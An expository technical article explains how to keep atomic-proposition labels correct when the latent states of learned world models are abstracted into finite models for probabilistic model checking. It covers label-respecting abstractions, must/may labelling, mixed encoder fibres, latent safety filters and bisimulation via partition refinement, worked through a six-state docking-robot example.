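# Keeping atomic-proposition labels intact when learned latent states are compressed into a finite model

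## From a learned world model to a finite model that can be checked

A world model is a learned program, in practice a neural network, that predicts how an environment will change when an agent, such as a robot or a video game player, acts in it. With a good enough world model, the agent can plan or practise on predicted experience instead of real experience. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) note in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that this is attractive for robots because running a partially trained robot in the physical world is often unsafe.

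In model checking, which comes from a different tradition, an engineer describes a system as a finite set of states with transitions between them and writes a requirement, such as "the robot never hits the wall", in a formal language called temporal logic. An algorithm then checks whether the description meets the requirement. If the transitions have probabilities, the algorithm can also compute how likely the system is to meet it. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the probabilistic version to the 1980s, when its inventors wanted to show that randomised algorithms were correct. Engineers have since applied it to airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft designs.

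*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a research agenda in which an agent learns a world model that a model checker can analyse, and the checker's output guides the agent or corrects its behaviour. Its working example is a warehouse robot that must "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions".

A standard model checker needs a manageable, finite number of states and a list of which basic statements, such as "the robot is touching the wall", are true in each one. A learned world model usually provides neither, because its states are long vectors of numbers with no such statements attached. Somebody has to sort the vectors into a manageable number of groups and list the statements that are true in each group. This works only if no group mixes situations where a statement is true with situations where it is false.

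### Two maps

The *environment state* is the true situation of the system, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and whether it is touching the wall. Statements about collisions are about environment states. The world model instead works with the *latent state*, the internal vector or code it uses to represent that situation. A learned function called the *encoder* produces the latent state.

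Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, gives three conditions for calling such a system a latent world model. The latent state must summarise more than the current observation, change over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflect the consequences of the agent's actions. The agent has a history h_t of observations and actions, the encoder computes z_t = φ(h_t), and the model learns a distribution p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t) over the next latent state given the current one and the action a_t. The encoder uses the history because a single observation is rarely enough. For example, a still camera image shows where a robot is but not how fast it is moving. For simplicity, we write φ(s) for the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, as if it did not also depend on the history.

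The *abstraction map*, written α, then sends each latent state to an *abstract state*, or *block*, which is a set of latent states that the finite model treats as one. A situation s therefore reaches the model checker as α(φ(s)). Some methods use one network for both maps. For example, *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) trains an encoder that directly outputs states of a discrete model meant for a model checker. It is still useful to distinguish the two maps, because either can lose the information that a label depends on.

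Both are meant to lose information. Kim argues that a latent state is better when it keeps what its role requires and drops what interferes. He sorts the literature into six roles, including prediction, planning and memory. None of the six is to keep the truth value of a chosen statement recoverable. An encoder trained for another purpose may do this anyway, but its training does not guarantee it.

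Video Pinball is a possible example of how this could go wrong. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learned to play Atari games entirely inside its world model, and it did comparatively badly on Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that training the model to reconstruct the screen did little to make it represent the ball, which occupies a single pixel. If they are right, the model's latent states would be a poor basis for judging statements about where the ball is.

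### Why discrete codes still need compressing

DreamerV2 replaced the continuous latent variables of its predecessor with discrete ones. Part of its latent state consists of 32 categorical variables, each with 32 possible values. In a comparison on 55 games, the categorical version did better than the continuous one on 42, worse on 8 and about the same on 5.

A model checker needs a finite set of states, and the set of discrete codes is finite, but it has 32^32 members, which is 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of the Bluetooth protocol that built and analysed Markov chains with more than 10^10 states, which is 38 orders of magnitude fewer. That study was possible because the protocol's regular structure let the checker store the model in compact symbolic form. There is little reason to expect the same regularity in the transitions of a trained neural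 network.

Most codes may never occur, and model checkers exploit this. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the model checker Storm, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) build the model of a children's board game by starting from the opening position and adding successor states until no new ones appear. A small version of the game has 90 states, and the full version has around 22,500.

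The trick does not carry over to DreamerV3, the next agent in the series. To keep training stable, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical distribution that the encoder and the dynamics predictor produce. Every value of every variable therefore has positive probability at every step, so a procedure that follows all transitions of positive probability would have to list every code. One could leave out the improbable codes, but the result would then be an approximation, and one would have to account for its error.

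The count of codes also covers only part of the state of a Dreamer model of this generation. The full state combines the discrete code with a recurrent vector of real numbers that carries information from earlier steps. In the default DreamerV3 model, which has 200 million parameters, that vector has 8,192 entries, and each categorical variable has 64 values instead of 32.

More recent models in the line no longer use discrete codes. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) compresses video frames into continuous representations. *CausalDreamer* (2026) builds on a model of the same design and represents each frame by 64 latent tokens with 64 channels each, which makes 4,096 real numbers between −1 and 1. Such a model has no discrete codes to check directly.

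### Labelled models

An *atomic proposition* is a basic statement that is true or false in each environment state. It is called atomic because it cannot be broken down into simpler statements (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*). The engineer fixes a finite set AP of atomic propositions in advance. A *labelling function* L then assigns each state a *label*, which is the subset of AP that is true there. Propositions in AP outside the label are false, so an empty label means that every proposition in AP is false.

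The simplest model with labels is the *labelled transition system*. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, a relation that lists which states can follow which, and a labelling function. It has no probabilities.

A *Markov chain* assigns a probability to each arrow. P(s, s′) is the probability that the system moves from s to s′ in one step, and for each s these probabilities add up to 1.

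A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds a choice of actions to a Markov chain. Volk and colleagues define it as a tuple (S, s₀, Act, P, AP, L), where S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state and Act is a finite set of actions. P gives a distribution over next states for each state and each action available in it. A Markov chain is an MDP with exactly one available action in each state. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, and fixing one turns an MDP into a Markov chain. A world model that leaves the agent's actions open therefore corresponds to an MDP. Adding a trained agent fixes the policy, so the two together correspond to a Markov chain.

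In ordinary model checking, labels are easy to define. For example, the board game in the Storm tutorial has propositions for "the players have won" and "the raven has won", and a few lines of code compute them from the variables that describe the position. A latent vector has no variable named "collision", so that label has to come from somewhere else.

### Temporal logic and model checking

A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula is true or false of the infinite sequence of labels that a single run of a system produces. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching tree of all runs from a state, so a formula can require some run, or every run, to have a property. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) bounds the probability of the runs that have the property.

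A handful of operators do most of the work. F φ ("eventually") holds if φ is true now or at some later step, and G φ ("always") holds if φ is true now and at every later step. The formula φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ is true now or at some later step and φ is true at every step before that. For a robot that has to reach a docking station, with the propositions *hit* (it is touching the wall) and *dock* (it is in the station), the two standard kinds of requirement look like this:

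- Safety: G ¬hit. The robot never touches the wall.
- Reach-avoid: ¬hit U dock. The robot reaches the station and does not touch the wall on the way.

Delgrange's warehouse requirement is slightly stronger than the reach-avoid (until) formula because it forbids collisions for all time, while the formula places no condition on what happens after docking. The two agree whenever a docked robot stays where it is and touches nothing.

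The PCTL formula P≤0.05 [F hit] holds in a state if the probability of ever touching the wall from there is at most 5%. For an MDP, this usually means that the bound must hold under every policy.

Volk and colleagues divide the work of a probabilistic model checker into building the model, checking it, and producing diagnostic information such as the best policy. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) notes that model checkers handle most properties in the checking step by reducing them to *reachability*, the probability of getting from a given state into a target set. For a query like F hit, the labels only determine which states belong to the target set. If the labels are wrong, the checker can do the arithmetic correctly and still return the probability of reaching a different set.

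### A docking robot in six states

The following example is small enough to work by hand. A robot drives towards a docking station, and its world model has six latent states. AP contains *hit* and *dock*. The robot's policy is fixed, so the model is a Markov chain. The chain starts in state 1.

| State | Label | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2 with probability 0.5, 3 with probability 0.5 |
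| 2 | none | 6 |
| 3 | none | 4 with probability 0.9, 5 with probability 0.1 |
| 4 | none | 6 |
| 5 | hit | 6 |
| 6 | dock | 6 |

In state 5 the robot scrapes the wall and drives on. In state 6 it has docked and stays there. We assume that the transition probabilities are correct and that all environment states the encoder sends to the same latent state agree on *hit* and on *dock*, so each latent state has a definite label.

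To find the probability that the robot ever touches the wall, let x_s be the probability of reaching a state labelled *hit* from state s. A model checker first sets x_s = 1 if s is labelled *hit*, and x_s = 0 if no path leads from s to such a state. For every other state, x_s is the average of its successors' values, weighted by their transition probabilities. The checker has to set the zeros before applying this rule because state 6, for example, leads only to itself, so the rule would give x₆ = x₆, which any number satisfies.

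For the robot this gives:

- x₅ = 1, because state 5 carries the label *hit*.
- x₂ = x₄ = x₆ = 0, because from these states the robot can only dock or remain docked.
- x₃ = 0.9 · x₄ + 0.1 · x₅ = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.1.
- x₁ = 0.5 · x₂ + 0.5 · x₃ = 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05.

The true probability of ever hitting the wall from state 1 is 0.05. The robot goes 1, 2, 6 with probability 0.5; 1, 3, 4, 6 with probability 0.45; and 1, 3, 5, 6 with probability 0.05. Only the last run passes through state 5.

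The requirement P≤0.05 [F hit] therefore holds in state 1, but any lower limit would fail. The reach-avoid formula ¬hit U dock has probability 0.95, since every run ends in the dock but the robot scrapes the wall first with probability 0.05. Without the probabilities, the chain becomes a labelled transition system, and the safety requirement G ¬hit fails because one of the three possible runs violates it. That verdict is correct but coarse, since it would be the same if the robot scraped the wall once in a million attempts.

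The answer changes again if the robot can choose its first move. Suppose state 1 had two actions, one leading to state 2 and the other to state 3. The model would then be an MDP, and the probability of a hit would be 0 under the policy that leads to state 2 and 0.1 under the policy that leads to state 3. The model would therefore fail a requirement that this probability be at most 5% under every policy.

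Because the exact answer for the six-state model is known to be 0.05, we can group the states of the original chain in different ways, run the same query on each smaller model, and compare the results with that value. A model this small would not otherwise need compression.

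## The rule that an abstract state has one label, and what fails without it

In symbols, the rule against mixing situations with different labels is that, for all environment states s and s′:

if α(φ(s)) = α(φ(s′)), then L(s) = L(s′).

An abstraction that meets this condition is *label-respecting*. An abstract state that breaks it, because it contains states with different labels, is *mixed*.

The rule holds exactly when there is a function L̂ from abstract states to labels such that L(s) = L̂(α(φ(s))) for every s. In other words, L *factors through* the abstraction. If the rule holds, L̂ gives each abstract state the label that its members share. Conversely, if such an L̂ exists, two situations in the same abstract state get the same value of L̂ and therefore have the same label. One can then look up the label knowing only the abstract state.

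Tumova and colleagues point out that the labelling function already partitions the states, with one part for each label that occurs. An abstraction respects the labels exactly when each of its blocks lies within one part. With k propositions there are at most 2^k parts, so a label-respecting abstraction can be very small. The docking robot needs only three blocks: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Merging states 4 and 5 would break the rule, because *hit* is true in 5 and false in 4.

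### Earlier names for the rule

The rule is older than learned world models. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe a method for checking programs and circuits that starts with a coarse finite model and splits an abstract state whenever it causes a false alarm. They say an atomic formula *respects* an abstraction function if the formula has the same truth value in any two states that the function merges. In the longer journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), an abstraction function is *appropriate* for a specification if every atomic subformula of the specification respects it.

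Merged states need to agree only on the propositions in the formula being checked. To check F hit on the docking robot, one may merge states 4 and 6, although *dock* is false in 4 and true in 6. From either state the robot can only dock or stay docked, so the checker still returns 0.05. But ¬hit U dock contains *dock*, so for that formula the same block mixes states with different labels. An abstraction built for one requirement therefore needs a new check before anyone uses it for another.

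Researchers who synthesise controllers for robots call such a partition *proposition preserving*. *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) defines this to mean that if a proposition holds in one continuous state, it holds in every other state in the same cell. *Source code for abstract.prop2partition*, from the Python controller-synthesis toolbox TuLiP, tests for this property. A region that carries a proposition must lie inside the set where the proposition is true. A region without it may overlap that set up to a small volume tolerance, so a region can pass even if the proposition is true in a small part of it and false in the rest.

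### What a label-respecting abstraction guarantees

Clarke et al. build the finite model by *existential abstraction*, which gives one block a transition to another whenever some member of the first can move to some member of the second. Every run of the original system then has a matching run through the blocks, but the blocks may also allow runs that the system cannot produce.

Their theorem covers ACTL*, a logic for properties of all runs in which negation appears only directly in front of atomic propositions. An example is "On every run, the robot never touches the wall." If the abstraction is appropriate for a formula and the formula holds in the finite model, it also holds in the original system.

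Their traffic light example shows that correct labels are not enough for an exact answer, which also depends on how the states in a block move. The light cycles through red, green and yellow, and the requirement is that it always turns red again. Green and yellow can be merged into one state, *go*, with a correct label, because the only proposition in the formula, "the light is red", is false in both. But green can change to yellow, so *go* has a transition to itself, and the finite model contains a run that stays in *go* forever. The requirement therefore fails in the model, although the real light meets it.

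### Merging states 4 and 5

Merging states in the docking robot's model can damage the labels while leaving the transitions intact. Suppose an engineer merges only states 4 and 5. Both lead to state 6 with probability 1, so the block {4, 5} does too, and state 3 now leads to the block with probability 1. The merge leaves only the block's label uncertain.

There are three common ways to choose an abstract state's label. A *majority* label is the label of the members that the robot visits most often. An *all-members* label, or must-label, contains a proposition only if it is true in every member. An *any-member* label, or may-label, contains a proposition if it is true in at least one member. State 4 has an empty label and accounts for nine out of ten visits to the block, so the block's majority label is empty.

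| Model | Label of {4, 5} | Probability of F hit | Probability of ¬hit U dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six states | not merged | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Majority | none | 0 | 1 |
| All-members | none | 0 | 1 |
| Any-member | hit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the majority label, no state in the model carries *hit*, so the robot passes any limit on collisions, including a limit of 1% that it really exceeds. It also passes G ¬hit, which it really fails. With the any-member label, it fails the 5% limit that it really meets. (Recording that one visit in ten is a hit would give 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the right answer, but frequency labels have conditions of their own, which a later section covers.)

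### Which verdicts remain sound

The wrong answers in the table err in different ways, and some are still useful. Suppose a formula must hold on all runs and has been rewritten so that negations appear only directly in front of atomic propositions. Suppose also that the finite model has a transition wherever at least one member of a block can make one. *A Bisimulation-like Algorithm for Abstracting Control Systems* (Wagenmaker and Ozay, 2016) gives this definition for verification.

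An all-members label can omit a proposition that is true in some members, but it never includes one that is false in any. A passing verdict is therefore sound if the formula uses its propositions without negation, as F dock does. It is not sound for G ¬hit, because the block {4, 5} counts as free of hits.

With an any-member label, by contrast, a pass for G ¬hit is sound, because no member of the block is a hit if *hit* is missing from the label. A pass for F dock is not sound, because a block that contains both a docked robot and one stuck a metre short would count as docked.

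A majority label can be wrong in either direction, so it supports neither kind of formula. In the docking example it agrees with the all-members label, but if most visits to the block had been hits, it would have agreed with the any-member label.

The reach-avoid formula ¬hit U dock needs an any-member label for *hit* and an all-members label for *dock*. A standard way to avoid tracking this difference is to replace every negated atomic proposition with a new one, and *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) assumes this replacement. If *clear* stands for ¬hit, the formula becomes clear U dock, and all-members labels are sound for both propositions, since a block is *clear* only if none of its members is a hit.

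With formulas in this form, the abstract label need not equal its members' labels. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) requires only that the abstract label be a subset of each member's label, and shows that if some controller can meet the specification in the abstract model, some controller can meet it in the original system. That paper also calls its one-sided condition "proposition preserving", so readers of the control literature must check which version is meant.

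A failing verdict is still unreliable, because it could come from a real violation, a label that is too cautious, or a run that exists only in the finite model. Some model checkers return "unknown" in such cases, and a later section explains how.

If the transition probabilities between blocks are exact, as they are for {4, 5}, the any-member label gives an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a hit, and the all-members label gives a lower bound. In the example, these bounds are 0.5 and 0, which contain the true probability of 0.05 but are too far apart to be of much help.

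Wagenmaker and Ozay note that the all-members and any-member conventions give the same labels on a proposition-preserving partition. Clarke and his co-authors use the any-member convention, defining an abstract state's label as the union of its members' labels, but their theorem applies only when the members have the same label. Conversely, if the two conventions agree on every block, no block contains states with different labels. Computing both therefore tests whether an abstraction follows the rule, provided the labels of all the members are known.

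### Blocks that are too coarse

The block {4, 5} is mixed because somebody merged two latent states that the encoder had kept apart. Splitting the block repairs it.

In a continuous space, this kind of mixing is hard to avoid with a regular grid. *Robust Decidability* gives the example of a proposition that is true where a polynomial g(x) is at most 0. The region's boundary is usually curved, and the edges of the grid cells may not follow it. A finer grid makes the cells that straddle the boundary smaller but generally doesn't eliminate them. TuLiP instead intersects each grid cell with the regions of a partition that already preserves the propositions, so every piece has a single label. Some pieces can be tiny, which may cause numerical problems, according to a warning in the code.

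### Fibres that are already mixed

The *fibre* of a latent state is the set of environment states that the encoder maps to it. The docking example assumed that all states in a fibre have the same values of *hit* and *dock*. Suppose instead that the encoder gives the same code to a robot scraping the wall and to one that passes a millimetre away. No partition of the latent space can separate these two situations, because if φ(s) = φ(s′), then α(φ(s)) = α(φ(s′)) for every α. This is true even of the partition that puts each latent state in its own block.

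Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove the corresponding result for *safety filters*, programs that check each action an agent proposes and switch to a backup controller if the action looks dangerous. They call a fibre *contaminated* for an action if the backup could still keep the robot safe after the action is taken from one state in the fibre but not from another. Any filter that receives only the latent state and the action must treat both states alike, so it is wrong about at least one of them, however good its classifier is.

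An encoder that works from camera images can separate two situations only if their images differ. If the first encoder discarded that difference, a second one can recover it from the images. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared safety filters that used a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, or a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. With all three calibrated to the same bound on accepted hazards, the filter with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

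Learned world models can have this problem too. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a central assumption of safe control in latent space, that the latent state contains the features needed to evaluate the safety constraint. Its experiments show that policies can be unsafe when those features are missing. Mootz and colleagues cite a result by Toso and colleagues that an encoder can minimise the error in predicting the next latent state while discarding every unstable mode of the system, meaning every direction in which small deviations grow.

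Mixed fibres are also hard to detect in data. A neural encoder with continuous outputs gives practically every logged image its own latent vector, so two situations with different labels almost never map to the same point. Mootz and colleagues therefore group nearby latent states and actions into cells and look for cells with both outcomes. A mixed cell could indicate a mixed fibre, or it could just be too large.

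### Labels that change between time steps

A model can also satisfy the rule but miss a collision. Suppose the docking robot's model advances half a second per step, and the scrape in state 5 lasts a tenth of a second. If the robot touches the wall just after one sample and is clear before the next, *hit* is false in every sampled state. Every block then has a definite, correct label, and the checker reports a hit probability of 0.

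Whether the scrape appears depends on how one turns a continuous movement into a sequence of labels. Tumova and colleagues describe several methods. One records a new label whenever a proposition changes, which would catch the scrape. Another reads the labels at fixed intervals and could miss it.

Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems*, label whole time intervals instead of instants. For each proposition they record one of four patterns: true throughout the interval, true only at the beginning, true only at the end, or never true. Brief contact with a wall in the middle of an interval fits none of these, and they exclude such cases by assuming that the system cannot cross the border of a proposition's region twice within one interval. Without their assumptions they would need two more patterns, and they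 say it is unclear how to construct a sound translation of the formulas. An engineer who uses their method has to show that the system meets the crossing assumption, which brief wall contact may well violate.

Mootz and colleagues have a simpler fix for safety requirements. When one action spans several simulator steps, the state at the end of the action records whether a violation occurred during it. For the robot, *hit* would then mean "has touched the wall since the last step". This makes F hit and G ¬hit correct again, but it loses the order of events within a step. If the robot scrapes the wall and then docks in the same step, the resulting state carries both *hit* and *dock*. The run can still satisfy ¬hit U dock, because "until" requires ¬hit only in the steps before docking. The stricter formula ¬hit U (dock ∧ ¬hit) rejects this run, but it also rejects one in which the robot docks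 cleanly and then touches the wall in the same step.

### When only a small fraction is mixed

Mixing that affects few states can be ignored if the probability of ever visiting those states is far below the limit in the requirement. Two labellings produce the same sequence of labels on every run that avoids the states where they differ, so using the wrong one changes the probability of any formula by at most the probability of ever visiting such a state.

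But safety requirements are about rare states. Before docking, the robot makes an average of 2.5 state visits, of which 0.05 are to state 5, so the majority label is right about *hit* on 98% of visits. The error bound and the actual error are both 0.05, which is the entire quantity the engineer wanted to know.

Small error rates also add up over time. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of landing in a mislabelled state, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of visiting at least one such state. A formula such as G ¬hit covers the entire run, so per-step accuracy is the wrong measure.

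The frequency of the rare members can also change, because the data that made the mixing look negligible came from a different policy than the planner's. In the version of the example where the robot chooses its first move, the majority label gives both choices a hit probability of 0, so a planner has no safety reason to avoid state 3. If the route through state 3 is slightly faster, the planner will always take it, and the true probability of a hit rises from 0.05 to 0.1.

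This is why methods for certifying a system usually require statements that hold for every state in a region, not just the typical one. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) use noisy data to estimate intervals for transition probabilities that hold, with a chosen level of confidence, for all the concrete states in each abstract region. Adding majority labels to such a model would make the final guarantee depend on an average.

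A filter that refuses every cell containing a logged hazard accepts none of those hazards, but it also refuses all the safe transitions in the same cells. Mootz and colleagues measure the share of safe transitions lost this way, which they call the *overlap*. They prove that any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazards must refuse at least this share. For the docking robot, refusing the block {4, 5} would prevent nine harmless visits for every scrape it prevented.

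## Bisimulation that preserves atomic propositions

A finite model with correct labels can still give wrong verdicts, because states in the same block may have different transitions. In the traffic light example, every label was correct, but merging green and yellow gave the finite model a run in which the light never turned red again. A *bisimulation* rules out such errors. It is an equivalence relation in which related states have the same labels and matching transitions into every equivalence class. If the blocks of an abstraction are the classes of a bisimulation, the finite model gives the same verdict as the original, whether pass or fail.

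*Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (Groote, Martens and de Vink, 2022) credits bisimulation to papers by Milner in 1980 and Park in 1981, and calls it the gold standard for comparing labelled transition systems.

### The definition for each kind of model

On a labelled transition system, an equivalence relation ~ is a bisimulation if s ~ t implies both of the following:

1. L(s) = L(t).
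2. For every transition s → s′ there is a transition t → t′ with s′ ~ t′.

Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them. The finite model, or *quotient*, has one state for each equivalence class. Ding, Lazar and Belta (2012), in *Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions*, state the label condition separately and call a relation that meets it "observation preserving". They need this condition to define the quotient, because a class whose states have different labels has no definite label.

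For a Markov chain, the label condition stays the same and the transition condition becomes P(s, C) = P(t, C) for every equivalence class C, where P(s, C) is the total probability of moving from s into C. Bisimilar states can therefore have different successors, as long as they enter each class with the same probability.

For an MDP, the simplest version requires this equality for each action separately. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) uses a looser version that ignores action names. If one state can produce a distribution over classes by choosing an action, the other must be able to produce the same distribution, either with a single action or by choosing among its actions at random. Any relation that meets the strict version also meets the looser one, so the guarantees below hold for both.

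### What bisimilar states have in common

CTL* contains both LTL and CTL. PCTL* extends PCTL in a similar way, allowing any combination of temporal operators inside a probability bound, while PCTL allows only one. CTL* and PCTL* both include the operator X ("next"), where X φ means that φ is true one step from now.

Bisimilar states of a transition system satisfy the same CTL* formulas. Ding and colleagues cite Browne and colleagues (1988), among others, for the result that bisimulation preserves LTL, CTL and the μ-calculus, which can express everything in CTL*. Song and colleagues give the corresponding theorem for MDPs and PCTL*.

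The proof is an induction on the structure of the formula. Suppose s ~ t.

- *Atomic propositions.* A proposition a is true in s if a ∈ L(s) and true in t if a ∈ L(t). Since L(s) = L(t), the two states agree on a.
- *Negation and conjunction.* If s and t agree on φ and on ψ, they agree on ¬φ and on φ ∧ ψ.
- *Temporal operators.* Take two runs that match, meaning that their states are bisimilar at every step. Whether a run satisfies X φ or φ U ψ depends only on the steps at which φ and ψ are true, and these are the same on both runs.
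- *"Some run satisfies ψ."* Given such a run from s, build a matching run from t one transition at a time, using the transition condition. The new run also satisfies ψ.
- *Probability bounds.* Because matching runs agree, only the sequence of classes that a run visits matters. Multiplying the probabilities step by step gives each finite sequence of classes the same probability from s as from t. In an MDP, every policy from s has a counterpart from t that produces the same probabilities, so the highest and lowest values agree as well.

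The induction uses label equality only in its base case, for atomic propositions, but every later step depends on that case. Without label equality, even the formula *hit* can be true in one of two related states and false in the other.

For Markov chains, the converse also holds: two states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas are bisimilar. Merging all bisimilar states therefore gives the smallest model that preserves every formula. This fails for MDPs, as a counterexample by Song and colleagues shows. In it, a state s can move to three end states with different labels. One of its actions reaches them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the other with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A second state r has the same two actions and a third, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The extra action does not change the highest or lowest probability of reaching any set of end states, and no PCTL* formula can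 distinguish r from s. But s cannot reproduce the extra action, because to reach the first end state with probability 0.4 it would have to choose each of its two actions with equal probability, and it would then reach the second with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3. Bisimulation therefore keeps s and r separate, which is safe but makes the model larger than the formulas require.

As described earlier, Nazeri and colleagues estimate intervals instead of exact transition probabilities. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) defines bisimulation for models with such intervals, again with L(s) = L(t) as a separate condition, and proves that bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. One example is a network of N sensors that send data over an unreliable channel. The model has 2^N states, but the quotient has N + 1, one for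 each possible number of failed sensors.

The size of this reduction depends on the choice of propositions. If the labels also recorded whether sensor 3 has failed, the quotient would grow from N + 1 states to 2N. If they recorded the status of every sensor, no two states would have the same label, and all 2^N would remain. An engineer who adds propositions in case they turn out to be useful may therefore end up with a larger quotient.

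### Finding the coarsest bisimulation

*Partition refinement* finds the bisimulation with the fewest classes. For a Markov chain, it works like this:

1. Put two states in the same block if and only if they have the same label.
2. Pick a block C, the *splitter*, and compute P(s, C) for every state s.
3. Split every block whose members have different values of P(s, C), so that each new block contains states with a single value.
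4. Repeat with other splitters until none of them splits anything. The partition is then *stable*.

For a transition system, the algorithm checks only whether each state has a transition into C, while for an MDP it compares the states' probabilities of entering C under each action.

The labels are used only to form the initial partition. Later steps only split blocks, so every partition respects the labels. Groote and colleagues describe the result as the coarsest stable partition that refines the initial one, and note that it coincides with bisimilarity. The order of the splitters affects the running time but not the result.

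The docking robot starts with the blocks {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Only the first has more than one member, so only it can split.

| Splitter | Probability of entering it from states 1, 2, 3, 4 | Partition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| {6} | 0, 1, 0, 1 | {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5}, {6} |
| {5} | 0, 0, 0.1, 0 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4}, {5}, {6} |

States 2 and 4 both move to state 6 with probability 1, so no splitter can separate them and the algorithm stops. In the quotient, state 1 moves to {2, 4} or to state 3 with probability 0.5 each, and state 3 moves to {2, 4} with probability 0.9 and to state 5 with probability 0.1. The probability of F hit from state 1 is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, as in the original. The quotient gives an exact answer to every PCTL* formula, but it has only one state fewer than the original six.

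Let n be the number of states and m the number of transitions. A simple version of the algorithm, by Kanellakis and Smolka, takes time proportional to mn on transition systems. Paige and Tarjan reduced this to m log n by involving a state in a new split only if its block has shrunk to at most half its earlier size. In a model with 22,500 states, about the size of the full board game in the Storm tutorial, this can happen at most 14 times to any one state. Groote and colleagues prove that no partition refinement algorithm has a better order of growth in the worst case. According to *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023), the m log n bound also holds for Markov chains, while the bound for MDPs has an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the number of available actions.

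These running times are good for a model that fits in memory, but the algorithm has to visit every state at least once, which is infeasible for DreamerV2's 1.5 × 10^48 codes. Exact refinement can also separate states because of tiny differences in learned probabilities. If a network predicts that the robot docks from state 2 with probability 0.998 and from state 4 with probability 0.999, the two states are not bisimilar, so they are not merged. Exact refinement may therefore merge almost no states in a trained model. The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no relation with a bisimulation distance, described in the next section.

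The same procedure applies to continuous state spaces if each block has a finite description, such as a set of linear inequalities. Wagenmaker and Ozay write Pre(C) for the set of states that can move into C in one step. The algorithm splits a block B into the part inside Pre(C) and the part outside it. The splitting may never end, because only special classes of continuous systems are guaranteed to have a finite bisimulation.

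Ding and colleagues avoid this problem for stable linear systems, whose state converges to the origin. They ignore what happens after the state enters a small target set around the origin and work outwards from that set, completing the bisimulation in one region before extending it to a larger one. A neural network's dynamics do not generally have the structure this method needs.

### What happens without labels

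Running partition refinement on the docking robot without the labels puts all six states in one initial block. That block is the only splitter, and every state moves into it with probability 1, so the partition is already stable. The quotient is a single state with a self-loop, and it matches the original's transitions exactly.

If labels are ignored, all states of a Markov chain are bisimilar, because the probabilities out of each state add up to 1. The same is true of any MDP in which all actions are available in all states. Groote and colleagues note the equivalent fact for deterministic transition systems. In these models, a condition on transitions alone does not separate any states, so the labels have to supply the first distinctions.

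Learned encoders can fail in the same way. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) points out that an encoder trained only to make the next latent state predictable can map every observation to the same point, which makes the prediction trivial. One way to prevent this is to make the model also predict something else, such as the pixels of the next image. The encoder must then separate situations in which this extra target differs, just as partition refinement separates states with different labels.

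Allen and colleagues prevent the collapse without reconstructing pixels or using rewards. They train one network to infer which action led from one state to the next, and another to distinguish real pairs of consecutive states from fake ones. This works well for control, but it does not protect labels. They compare their method with an abstraction by Misra and colleagues that merges two states if both have the same probabilities for what came before and for what comes next. This abstraction would merge states 4 and 5 of the docking robot, a hit and a safe state, because the robot always enters each from state 3 and leaves each for state 6. Allen and colleagues' conditions are slightly weaker than Misra's, so they allow the same merge.

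### Rewards in place of labels

In reinforcement learning, "bisimulation" usually refers to a relation based on rewards. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, take their definition from Givan and colleagues (2003). Related states s and t must satisfy, for every action a and every equivalence class C,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a),

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The definition contains no labelling function.

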